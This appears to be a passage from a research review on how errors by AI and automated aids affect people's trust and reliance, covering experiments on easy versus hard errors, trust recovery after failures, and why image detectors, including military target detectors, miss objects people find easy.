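People who had seen easy errors ended with slightly lower expectations of AI, relative to where they had started, than people who had seen hard errors (a difference of 0.09 on the rating scale, *p* = 0.036). The evidence is weak, because the *p*-value is for a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The questions were also about AI in general, such as whether using it increases one's productivity, rather than the tool participants had just watched.

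In an unplanned analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that when the tool made five errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less if the errors were on the simpler diagrams. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI systems can fail at simple things. The result needs a new test because it came from dozens of comparisons between small groups, although it remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

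The main result is evidence against a large effect on use, because Anthis and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of about 5 cents most of the time. They could easily have missed a difference of 2 cents, though that would be about as large as the effect of two extra errors.

Bids also changed little in response to what people had seen. When the tool's success rate dropped from 90% to 50%, the expected value of a chance at 50 cents fell by 20 cents, but average bids fell by only 6. Participants may have doubted their own prompts as much as the tool. At that rate, the 5-point difference in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment would move bids by less than 1 cent. People could therefore have drawn the same conclusions from easy errors in both experiments without visibly changing their bids.

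### Expected patterns and clear patterns

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which distinguishes alignment from clarity, two things that usually go together. Alignment is how well the pattern of a tool's successes and failures matches what people expected. Clarity is how certain people are about what the tool can and cannot do. People quickly become certain about a tool that behaves as expected, because they need only a few observations to confirm their guess. But they can also become certain about a tool with an unexpected pattern if the pattern is simple enough or they have enough experience of it.

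A calculator, for example, is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at almost everything else. Nobody expects it to have human abilities, and people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does.

Both patterns of error in the diagram experiment were easy to learn because the failures in each were all at one end of the range, and participants saw the diagrams in order of rising or falling complexity. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on the simplest diagrams might have found this odd but could still predict when it would fail again. If reliance depends more on clarity than on alignment, easy and hard errors should have had similar effects, and they did.

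The average bid combines bids for new diagrams that ranged from simple to complex. A participant who learned the pattern might also have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. The average therefore can't distinguish participants who ignored where the errors fell from those who used that information well.

Anthis and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by making the errors harder to predict. The tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character, or fail at random. They expect an unclear pattern of errors to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one. A detector that misses tanks from certain camera angles may well have an unclear pattern. An analyst who saw it miss one tank and find the next, in photographs that looked equally easy to her, would have trouble predicting whether it would find the third.

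### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in their tasks, in what people learned about the errors and in what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Task | What varied | Feedback | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics | Difficulty of one failed problem | Whether that answer was right | Predicted success on a hard problem | About 5 points lower after an easy failure |
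| Delegating 60 mathematics problems | Human-like or "black box" description | Result of each choice | Who should solve 20 more problems | Full use of AI: 34% with the human-like description, 15% without |
| Reading a chatbot's parenting advice | Reasonableness of two useless answers | None, but the answers were visible | Choice of link | Chatbot chosen by 39% after unreasonable errors, 49% after reasonable ones |
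| Watching a tool produce diagrams | Number of errors and complexity of the failed diagrams | Every result, then a summary | Bids to use the tool | $0.23 after easy errors, $0.25 after hard ones; not significant |

The diagram experiment can't show that Madhavan and colleagues' result was wrong, because its participants were not searching for targets and had no advice to accept or reject. Anthis and colleagues based their prediction on findings by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux that people judge a machine to be less accurate after it makes errors on easy cases. Anthis and colleagues did not reproduce the corresponding drop in use.

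The easy and hard diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most people could draw either. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, about 9% of people failed the easy problems that the tool got wrong, and 77% failed the hard ones. When the tool made five errors, they covered half of the ten diagrams, so the "easy" errors included some diagrams of middling complexity. Under the ability model, failures on tasks of similar difficulty should have similar effects on trust.

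The summary of errors may also have mattered. In Lu and Yin's experiments, people who learned a model's overall accuracy stopped relying on their own impressions of it. A participant who has just read that the tool failed on three diagrams in ten has less reason to consider which diagrams it failed on. Parents who read about the chatbot weren't given such a figure and had to guess how good it was from five conversations.

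The alternatives people had also differed. Parents could pick the articles instead of the chatbot without giving anything up, so a slight loss of trust was enough to change their decision. Participants in the diagram experiment had no other way to earn the reward, but they could respond to a slight loss of trust by bidding a cent or two less. An analyst who can quickly search a photograph herself is more like the parents.

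*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a more natural setting, a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. The agents could answer some questions by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, but players could mute an agent for the rest of a game. After an opening clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the agent.

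That clue was hard, since each question began with its hardest clues. The answer was more like the chatbot's baby food advice than a missed tank, because it looked absurd once people knew the correct one. Across the tournament, an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether players muted it. Players also tended to mute agents late, with 73% of muting decisions coming after the point that would have been best in hindsight. These results do not suggest that players usually abandoned an agent over one striking mistake, but Gor and colleagues did not compare errors on easy and hard clues.

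On the questions that teams answered together, players still saw a muted agent's suggestions and could accept them.

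## The first failure and the slow return of trust

An analyst whose detector misses a tank on Monday will usually still be using it on Friday, after it has classified another thousand photographs correctly. The miss does little harm if her trust has returned by then, but otherwise she may spend months overruling correct results.

Researchers make three claims about how an aid's errors affect trust over time, and each could be true without the others. One is that the first error a person sees lowers trust more than later errors do, which is the first-failure effect in its strict sense. Another is that an early error does more lasting harm than a late one. The third is that trust falls faster than it recovers.

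*Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002) distinguished the effects of an aid's first failure from those of later ones. Sanchez (2006) summarises the reasoning in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*. During a long run of correct advice, people come to expect more of the aid, so its first error reduces their trust more than later errors do. The size of the effect then depends largely on what people hear about the aid before they use it. Sanchez cites one experiment that supported the effect and another that contradicted it.

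### A wrong diagnosis on a simulated spacecraft

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tracked trust before and after a failure. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students practised for about four hours, learned to diagnose seven faults by hand, and had to pass a test on a second day. In the experiment, an automated aid diagnosed each fault. Students could accept its diagnosis at once, or first open the tank levels, flow rates and graphs needed to check it. Reichenbach and colleagues warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check every diagnosis.

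The aid was always right in a short practice run, but its first diagnosis after that was wrong for half the students. The other half saw no early failure. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

The trust ratings come from the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, with 22 students in each. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before they began and after each half hour. Among those who saw no early failure, trust started fairly high and rose for an hour and a half. The wrong diagnosis at the end then brought it slightly below its starting point.

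Among students who saw an early failure, trust was still sharply down at the end of the first half hour, after five correct diagnoses. The immediate fall may have been larger, but nobody rated the aid straight after the failure. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten diagnoses but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for one early failure. This figure goes slightly beyond their data, because the last rating before the second failure came after 15. It also refers only to the students' trust returning to its starting level. They still trusted the aid less than the students who saw no early failure, whose trust had grown in the meantime.

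Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They add that they hid the question about trust among 17 others to keep students from guessing its purpose. They caution that people's habits with automation usually develop over months and years, while in the experiment they had only a few hours to develop.

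### Early errors and late errors

Sanchez tested whether the timing of errors matters. In his main experiment, 60 participants aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75 operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. They could hold down the space bar to look outside and check for themselves, but they couldn't do their other task, keeping the vehicle on course, while they did so. The system made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second periods, so it was about 95% reliable for everyone. Depending on the group, the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half hour or only in the second.

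Participants rated their trust once, at the end. Those who had seen all the errors in the second half hour trusted the system less than either of the other groups. The experiment can't show whether late errors do more lasting harm than early ones, because Sanchez did not follow the late-error group any further. The early-error group had just spent half an hour with a system that worked perfectly, and their higher ratings suggest that this had restored at least some of their trust.

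The time since the last error doesn't fully explain the difference. People who saw errors throughout the hour also saw one about two minutes before the end, yet they trusted the system more than the late-error group did. The late-error group saw about twice as many errors in the final half hour and none before that. Sanchez suggests that the perfect first half hour may have raised their expectations. Wickens and Xu apply the same reasoning to the first failure.

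Early errors may also slow learning. People adjusted to the kind of error their system made, checking its warnings if it raised false alarms and looking out for deer if it missed them. The late-error group showed this full pattern soon after the errors began, while the other groups took longer, especially in how they responded to warnings. People who already know how an aid behaves when it works well may find it easier to recognize how it is failing.

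### Trust as something that fades back

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated juice plant produced an early mathematical model of trust over time. Their operators' trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon after the plant ran properly again. In the model, trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, on how well the plant is performing and on the size of any fault. A simplified version is

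*T*<sub>now</sub> = *φT*<sub>before</sub> + (1 − *φ*)*L* − *F*

Here *L* is the level at which trust settles when everything works, *F* is the immediate effect of a fault, and *φ* is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose trust has settled at 8 out of 10, *φ* is 0.6 and a single fault lowers it by 3 points. Trust falls to 5, then recovers 40% of the remaining gap on each trial, reaching 6.2, 6.9, 7.4 and 7.6 on the next four trials.

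*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which the effects of faults were spread over several trials, whether the faults were brief or continuous.

In Lee and Moray's experiment, the effect of a fault on trust depended on what had come before it, whereas the simplified equation gives faults of the same size the same effect. According to Sanchez, a fault lowered trust significantly after a period of reliable operation but had little effect after other faults. During a long series of faults, trust even began to rise, perhaps because the operators had grown used to a faulty plant.

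### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang treat trust as a running tally of evidence. Their model uses a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Each success adds to *α* and each failure adds to *β*. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

A failure can add more to *β* than a success adds to *α*. Suppose an analyst starts out as if she had seen 9 successes and 1 failure, so her trust is 0.9. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 5, one failure lowers her trust to 9/15, or 0.6. She then needs 45 successes to bring it back to 0.9 (54/60).

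Part of this slow return has nothing to do with the extra weight. Someone who expects an aid to be right nine times in ten needs nine successes to balance each failure, even if she counts both equally. In general, the number of successes needed is the weight of the failure multiplied by trust/(1 − trust):

| Trust before the failure | Successes needed if a failure counts as 1 | Successes needed if a failure counts as 5 |
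|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 |
| 95% | 19 | 95 |

The roughly 20 correct diagnoses in the spacecraft experiment don't prove that students gave failures extra weight. A student who expected the aid to be right 80% of the time and counted one failure as five would need 20 successes to offset it, while a student who expected 95% and counted successes and failures equally would need 19. To tell these students apart, experimenters need to know how often each expected the aid to be right, which a ten-point trust rating doesn't measure.

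In the tally, later failures also reduce trust less than the first, even though the tally doesn't account for surprise. After 45 successes, the analyst's trust is back at 0.9, but it now rests on much more evidence. A second failure therefore lowers it only to 54/65, or 0.83, whereas the first lowered it to 0.6. This may also be why trust fell less after the second failure in the spacecraft experiment.

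A simple tally ignores the order of events. If the analyst sees 20 successes and then a failure, her trust ends at 29/35, or 0.83, just as it would if the failure came first. But Sanchez's three groups saw the same number of errors and ended with different levels of trust. Lee and Moray's model fits this result better because in it the effect of an old fault fades. A tally could do the same if it gave less weight to older evidence.

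### Using the aid after a failure

A fall in trust doesn't always change what people do. Sanchez cites a 1996 experiment by Riley in which people didn't use the automation any less after each failure.

One explanation is that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, as Lee and Moray's juice-plant operators did. If an operator's trust falls from 8 to 6 while her self-confidence is 5, she has no reason to switch to manual control. If her self-confidence were 7, the same fall would lead her to switch.

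Sanchez also compared how many people checked the view outside just before and just after each error, and found no clear jump overall. The main exception came after the first error in the late-error groups, which followed half an hour without errors. Among the younger participants, five more people out of ten checked during warnings if their system missed deer, and three more out of ten did so if it raised false alarms. When errors came throughout the hour, the first one did not change how many people checked during warnings.

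This gives some support for a first-failure effect on reliance, but only after a long run without errors. Groups of ten are also too small to give firm results. In one early-error group, four fewer people checked between warnings after the first error than before it.

Job experience may change how people respond to a system's errors. Sanchez ran the same task with 20 young men who had operated farm vehicles, and compared them with 20 of the younger participants who had not. The farmers checked the system's warnings more often, although their trust ratings were no lower. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to robust equipment and may take any error as a sign of a permanent malfunction. They also know how damaging a collision during harvest would be. But professional experience doesn't always make people more cautious. In Riley's experiment, pilots relied on faulty automation more than students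 did. Riley attributed this to the fact that errors mattered little in his task, which was to tell letters from numbers.

### How seeing a failure protects people

An early failure can make people better at catching a later one. In the spacecraft experiment, the aid's last diagnosis was wrong for everyone, and Reichenbach and colleagues counted the students who followed it:

| Experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
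|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant, but the numbers are small. If one more student who had seen an earlier failure had followed the wrong advice, it would no longer have been significant. The number of correct diagnoses before the last one made no significant difference, so there is no evidence that the protection wore off during the two hours.

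Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. They kept checking at this level while their trust recovered, so the failure was still affecting how carefully they worked even as its effect on their trust ratings faded. The extra checking did not significantly increase the time they took to decide.

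More checking may not be the only reason they caught the last error. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues report in the same paper, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Seeing the aid fail once may make people pay more attention to the readings they open.

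The protection may not extend to a different kind of error. In Sanchez's experiments, the last of the 11 errors was always the opposite of the first ten, either a miss after ten false alarms or a false alarm after ten missed deer. Of the 140 participants, 12% caught it, compared with 54% for the other errors. They had learned where to look for the usual error, so they looked less often where the unusual one occurred.

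An analyst who sees her detector miss a tank in an open field will probably search the next open field more carefully. She needs the least protection there, because she would notice most missed tanks anyway. Seeing the miss also doesn't help her recognize when the detector has marked a rock as a vehicle.

Checking must also be able to show whether the aid was right. The students on the simulated spacecraft could use the readings to confirm or refute any diagnosis, so when they doubted a correct one, they checked it and then accepted it. An analyst who doubts the aid's advice on a hard photograph may learn nothing from another look, and may reject the advice even though it was right.

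### When people cannot see an aid improve

In two driving-simulator experiments, Kraus and colleagues (*The More You Know*, 2019) measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive. Trust rose during the first interactions, fell when the system malfunctioned or asked the driver to take over, and later recovered.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found a case where it did not. In their first experiment, 98 people judged whether blue or orange was the more common colour in each of 300 images. The colours were split 51 to 49, and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. An aid gave its answer first. Its reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten images and received no feedback on their own answers or the aid's.

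Trust started high and fell in the group with the declining aid, as one would expect. But it also fell in the group whose aid was improving, even though that aid ended with 50 correct answers in a row. Both groups saw the same number of errors, about 75, so if trust depended only on that number, it should have ended at the same level in both. If people gave more weight to recent evidence, trust in the improving aid should have ended higher than it started.

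*Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, an article on a Dalhousie University blog by one of the study's authors, offers an explanation. Without feedback, people who weren't judging the aid's performance for themselves couldn't know it was improving. Even those who tried would have seen little change. Suppose a participant is right on 60% of the images and judges them independently. She would disagree with a randomly guessing aid on 50% of the images and with a perfect aid on 40%.

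In a second experiment, trust rose when the aid's reliability increased from 70% to 100%, although this would change the rate of agreement even less. Poor visibility therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, a bad start may have persuaded people that the aid was useless, leaving them little reason to look for improvement. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend introducing people to an aid only once it is sufficiently reliable.

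People also have trouble judging changes in reliability when they can watch the outcomes. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had people observe a simulated robot in virtual reality and found that their reports of changes differed from what the probabilities would predict.

### Ways to speed up recovery

In most of these experiments, trust returned, if at all, because people kept seeing correct advice. They had little choice, since the aid diagnosed every fault on the spacecraft and the deer warnings appeared whether or not participants wanted them. An analyst who switches her detector off after a bad miss sees none of its later successes. If she left it running in the background, with its answers hidden until she had given her own, she would still see how often it was right.

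Users also have to be able to see the evidence. Feedback is the obvious way to show it, and Lu and Yin's participants relied on a model's overall accuracy rather than their own impressions once they knew the figure. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines feedback for aids whose reliability changes during use. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants used aids of this kind without feedback.

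Feedback can also lower trust, because it reveals errors that people had overlooked on hard images. Feedback will help restore trust in a detector only if the detector performs better than its user believes.

Explaining why the aid failed can restore trust faster than many successes can, but in the 2003 studies with photographs of soldiers, explanations restored trust even when the aid did not deserve it. If the analyst also learns from the explanation which photographs the error is relevant to, she need not lose trust in the detector's other results.

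### Recovery after easy and hard errors

Reichenbach and colleagues, Sanchez, and Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure recovery separately for easy and hard errors. The ability model from the previous section does predict a difference. With the same invented failure rates, it is possible to work out how many correct answers an analyst who began 90% sure that her detector was good would need to see before she was that sure again:

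| Error | Belief after the error | Correct answers needed on easy images | Correct answers needed on hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, if errors follow human difficulty | 31% | 15 | 11 |
| Hard, if errors follow human difficulty | 82% | 4 | 3 |
| Either, if errors are unrelated to human difficulty | 75% | 5 | 5 |

Trust takes longer to recover after an error on an easy image for two reasons. The error lowers the user's trust further, and each later success on an easy image restores little of it because poor detectors also get most easy images right. Successes on hard images are stronger evidence that the aid is reliable, but without feedback the user can seldom be sure the aid was right.

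If the detector errs more often on images that people find harder, the analyst is therefore right to wait for 15 correct answers on easy images. Otherwise, 5 should be enough after any error, and she misses good advice while she waits for more.

The existing experiments differ in how easily people could tell that the aid was right. On the simulated spacecraft, anyone who paid attention to the readings could tell. In Sanchez's task, participants could almost always tell by glancing outside, since only two ever seem to have looked out and overlooked a deer. In the colour task, nobody could be sure of an answer. Trust recovered at least partly in the spacecraft experiment and apparently in Sanchez's, but fell in the colour task when the aid started at 50%. This pattern fits the idea that people must be able to see the aid's successes to regain trust, but the tasks differ in too many other ways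 to prove it.

Some experimenters deliberately make their aids fail more often on harder problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) did this in a ship collision-avoidance task, on the grounds that the pattern is highly plausible for real automation. Such experiments produce few errors on easy problems, so they offer little chance to study how people recover from them.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) comes closer, since it examines how exposure to an aid and the salience of its errors affect how well people estimate its reliability. A direct test of recovery would give two groups a detector that makes one error, on an easy image for one group and on a hard image for the other. Both groups would learn the right answer after every image, and the detector would make no more errors for several hundred images. Trust should recover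 equally fast in both groups if all that matters is noticing the error, and more slowly after the easy error if people also take it as a sign of low ability.

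## Whether image detectors fail on targets people find easy

When a detector misses an obvious tank, an analyst who expects it to miss hidden vehicles too is relying on human projection. She is right only if images that are hard for people are also hard for machines. This is partly true in image recognition, where machines do worse on images that people find hard but also make many mistakes on images that people find easy.

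### Human and machine difficulty

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 image classifiers with human annotators on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as ships, dogs and trucks. The classifiers were right 84.5% to 90% of the time, and the annotators about 82%.

Liu and colleagues first sorted photographs by how hard they were for machines, using a classifier's confidence in its answer or the share of other classifiers that were right. Human accuracy rose only about a tenth as fast as machine accuracy from the hardest photographs to the easiest. When they instead sorted the photographs by how hard they were for people, using how long people took and how much they disagreed, both people and machines did worse on the harder photographs. Xu and colleagues also found that models' accuracy broadly fell along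 with people's as distortion made photographs harder to recognise.

Both of Liu and colleagues' results can be true if easy photographs far outnumber hard ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 photographs are easy and 200 are hard. A person is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, while a classifier is wrong on 8% and 30%. The classifier is nearly four times as likely to fail on a hard photograph, yet 64 of its 124 errors are on easy ones. If the person's and the classifier's errors are independent within each group, the person will be right on about 70% of the photographs the classifier gets wrong, compared with 89% of those it gets right.

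The human annotators probably made some careless mistakes, which could happen on any photograph. How hard a photograph is for people may therefore be more closely related to how hard it is for machines than these results suggest.

Researchers also measure how far two observers' errors overlap, using a score called error consistency:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

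*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that models usually learn from, reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for agreement between people and models. A person and a model agree on an image when both get it right or both get it wrong. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always fail on the same images. If a person and a model were each right on 80% of images and their score was 0.3, the person would be wrong on 44% of the images the model gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were unrelated. The person would get the other 56% of those images right.

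Real image classifiers therefore seem to fall between the two cases in the earlier example. After her detector fails on one easy target, the analyst should be 31% sure that it is good in one case and 75% sure in the other.

How long people can look at a picture also affects how many of a machine's errors are on targets they find easy. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people identified 98.9% of rotated objects when they had unlimited time, and they took two seconds on average. They did much worse when they saw the pictures for only 40 milliseconds. Some pictures were misidentified by every network but few people, and others by most people but no network.

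Because people and machines often fail on different images, they can correct each other. Liu and colleagues kept the classifier's answer when its confidence was above 0.6 and otherwise used one annotator's. This raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, even though the annotator was less accurate than every classifier. Adding the most helpful second classifier instead of the annotator raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 points, because the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

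The simple rule achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the classifier had it would have gained 7.3 to 11.4 points. The rule also depends on the classifier being unsure when it is wrong, so it would not help with a tank that a detector confidently treats as part of the background.

### Why a detector misses a visible vehicle

A detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects it should find. It learns whatever features distinguish those objects from their surroundings in those photographs, such as the shadow beside a parked car. Those features may disappear if the terrain, season, camera or viewing angle changes, even though a person still recognises the car at a glance.

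Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100%. It combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across a range of confidence thresholds. In a common version, AP50, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A detector with an AP50 of 60% does not necessarily miss 40% of the objects.

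Unfamiliar places can lower this score considerably. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah with the same resolution. The detectors scored 53% to 63% AP50. After they were retrained on artificial images made to resemble Utah, they scored 69% to 75%, so at least part of the shortfall came from the unfamiliar surroundings.

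Detectors lose even more accuracy when they move from ground-level photographs to aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that AP50 fell by 50% for one standard detector and 30% for another. The survey attributes this to altitude and differences between cameras. A person seen from high up may cover only a few pixels, so human viewers would miss many of these targets too.

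In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, which included battle tanks. None of the detectors had trained on this footage. The best one scored 29.7% AP50 on footage from the ground and 18.7% on footage from the air. After further training on drone images of Chinese cities, its score rose to 25.8% on the aerial footage but fell to 21.9% on the ground footage.

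Liezenga and colleagues could not separate the effect of viewing angle from the effects of place and season, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage came from Norway. Some of the Norwegian footage showed snow.

Object size made a larger difference. On a stricter version of AP, the best scores were 8.1% for small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels), 33.8% for medium ones and 58.9% for large ones (more than 96 by 96). *LiG-DETR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer detector on drone images with unfamiliar weather and lighting, with scores of 16.5%, 39.2% and 57.1%. Small objects are hard for people too, who struggle to make out a vehicle a few pixels wide. But the detectors scored far below 100% even on large objects, which people would seldom overlook.

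Detectors can also fail on easy targets that were missing from their training data. The drone images of Chinese cities contained no tanks, so a detector trained on them could find a tank only by its resemblance to cars, vans, trucks and buses. Some detectors drew a box around a tank but left out its barrel, which the human labellers had included. This lowered their scores even though they had found the tank, so low scores can overstate how many vehicles a detector misses.

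Adding pictures of tanks to training data may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a collection of public photographs of military vehicles in which most images are high quality and centred on the vehicle. A detector trained on such pictures learns from few examples of a tank at the edge of a hazy frame.

A new camera can cause errors even when the object stays the same. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested drone detectors on heat images. Moving a detector from one camera system to another lowered its score from 0.690 to 0.459. On another set of images, the share of detections that were false rose from 3% to 76% when the detector had been trained on different data. The scenes and camera positions also differed, so the sensor may not account for the whole change.

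These studies are good evidence that detectors fail when conditions change. But none of them measured how many people would have missed the same objects, so they can't show what share of the failures were on targets people find easy.

### Easy questions for general models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that people find easy. These were general models that answer questions about text and images, not detectors that imagery analysts use. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming.

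The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. At least three of four people had correctly answered the original question in each group. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested.

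People and models also found different kinds of question hard. People did best on vision questions (84% correct) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Even within vision, models did worse on questions that all four people solved (81%) than on those that one person got wrong (88%).

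We can't use these figures to predict how often a model will fail on ordinary images, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one trial model had answered wrongly. People also worked without calculators or other aids, which may have made the mathematics questions harder for them. Still, the test shows that a very capable model can fail at something most people can see.

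### A failing condition or an isolated fault

Some errors on easy images occur because the detector regularly does badly in a particular condition. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for such conditions using 5,453 artificial aerial photographs of nine kinds of scene. They tested three detectors, training each separately on three collections of real photographs. All nine combinations of detector and training collection scored below their own average on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes.

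Panev and colleagues then added to the training data a few thousand real photographs of the kinds of scene the detectors had handled poorly. Scores rose in eight of the nine cases, in one from 81.6% to 95.0% AP50. In a comparison using one of the three collections, adding the same number of randomly chosen photographs made two of the three detectors worse on most kinds of scene. The detectors had lacked relevant examples, and any one of their errors in a city could have been a sign of this. The researchers measured the gains on artificial photographs, so the gains on real ones may differ.

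Other errors are a poor guide to how a model will do on similar images. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions in groups of four variants. When one of the 12 best models failed on one variant, it usually answered the other three correctly on every try. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but rarely on the other three.

About half of the models' shortfall on the strict test came from questions that a model answered wrongly on all six attempts. An analyst who runs a photograph through her detector again may therefore get the same wrong answer, even if the detector would succeed on the next photograph of the same field.

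Checking with a second model may not catch a detector's mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, examined tasks on which at least five models failed. On the median task, 80% of those models failed for the same reason. If two detectors miss the same tank, they may share a fault, but that doesn't show whether either will miss other tanks.

After a detector makes an error, an analyst should change her expectations most for images that share the suspected cause. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her detector has a weakness in detecting tanks photographed from directly above. If it has the weakness, it misses half of these tanks and 1% of tanks seen from other angles. If it doesn't, it misses 2% of tanks from any angle. She then sees it miss a tank from directly above, which raises the chance of the weakness to 86%.

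| Next tank | Chance of a miss, before the error | Chance of a miss, after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from directly above | 12% | 43% |
| Seen from another angle | 1.8% | 1.1% |

If the detector finds the next five tanks photographed from directly above, the chance that it has the weakness falls to 18%, and the miss was probably an isolated fault.

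## How analysts can judge a detector in service

An analyst can't tell an isolated fault from a failing condition just by noticing mistakes as she works. Much of the evidence she needs has to come from the organisation that runs the detector.

### Detectors in military use

The best-known military detector comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. More than 100,000 people now use a related program, the Maven Smart System (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), but that number doesn't show how many of them accept its detections.

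Officials mostly quote figures for speed and volume. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director, said that one unit had cut the time from sensing to engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, May 2025). He also said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with Maven's help (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*). Neither figure measures accuracy, since analysts who get through more images may find a larger or smaller share of the targets in them. Accuracy figures from Maven's early years describe older models and are now mainly of historical interest.

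NGA has also begun to accredit detection models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria, introduced a standard summary sheet for each model and accredited two models. An accredited model has met the agency's criteria, but an analyst deciding whether to follow it on a photograph of a snow-covered airfield also needs its error rates in similar conditions.

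In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director of analysis at NGA, writes that many analysts still scan images by hand and treat automated results as advice, even when models outperform people working alone. Her essay argues for wider use of computer vision and is an insider's assessment rather than a survey of analysts. She attributes their caution largely to accountability, because analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to military action. They also have little official guidance on how to treat a detector's confidence scores. If she is right, many analysts would check a detector's work by hand even if it never made an obvious mistake, so their checking is not evidence that errors on easy targets have lowered their trust.

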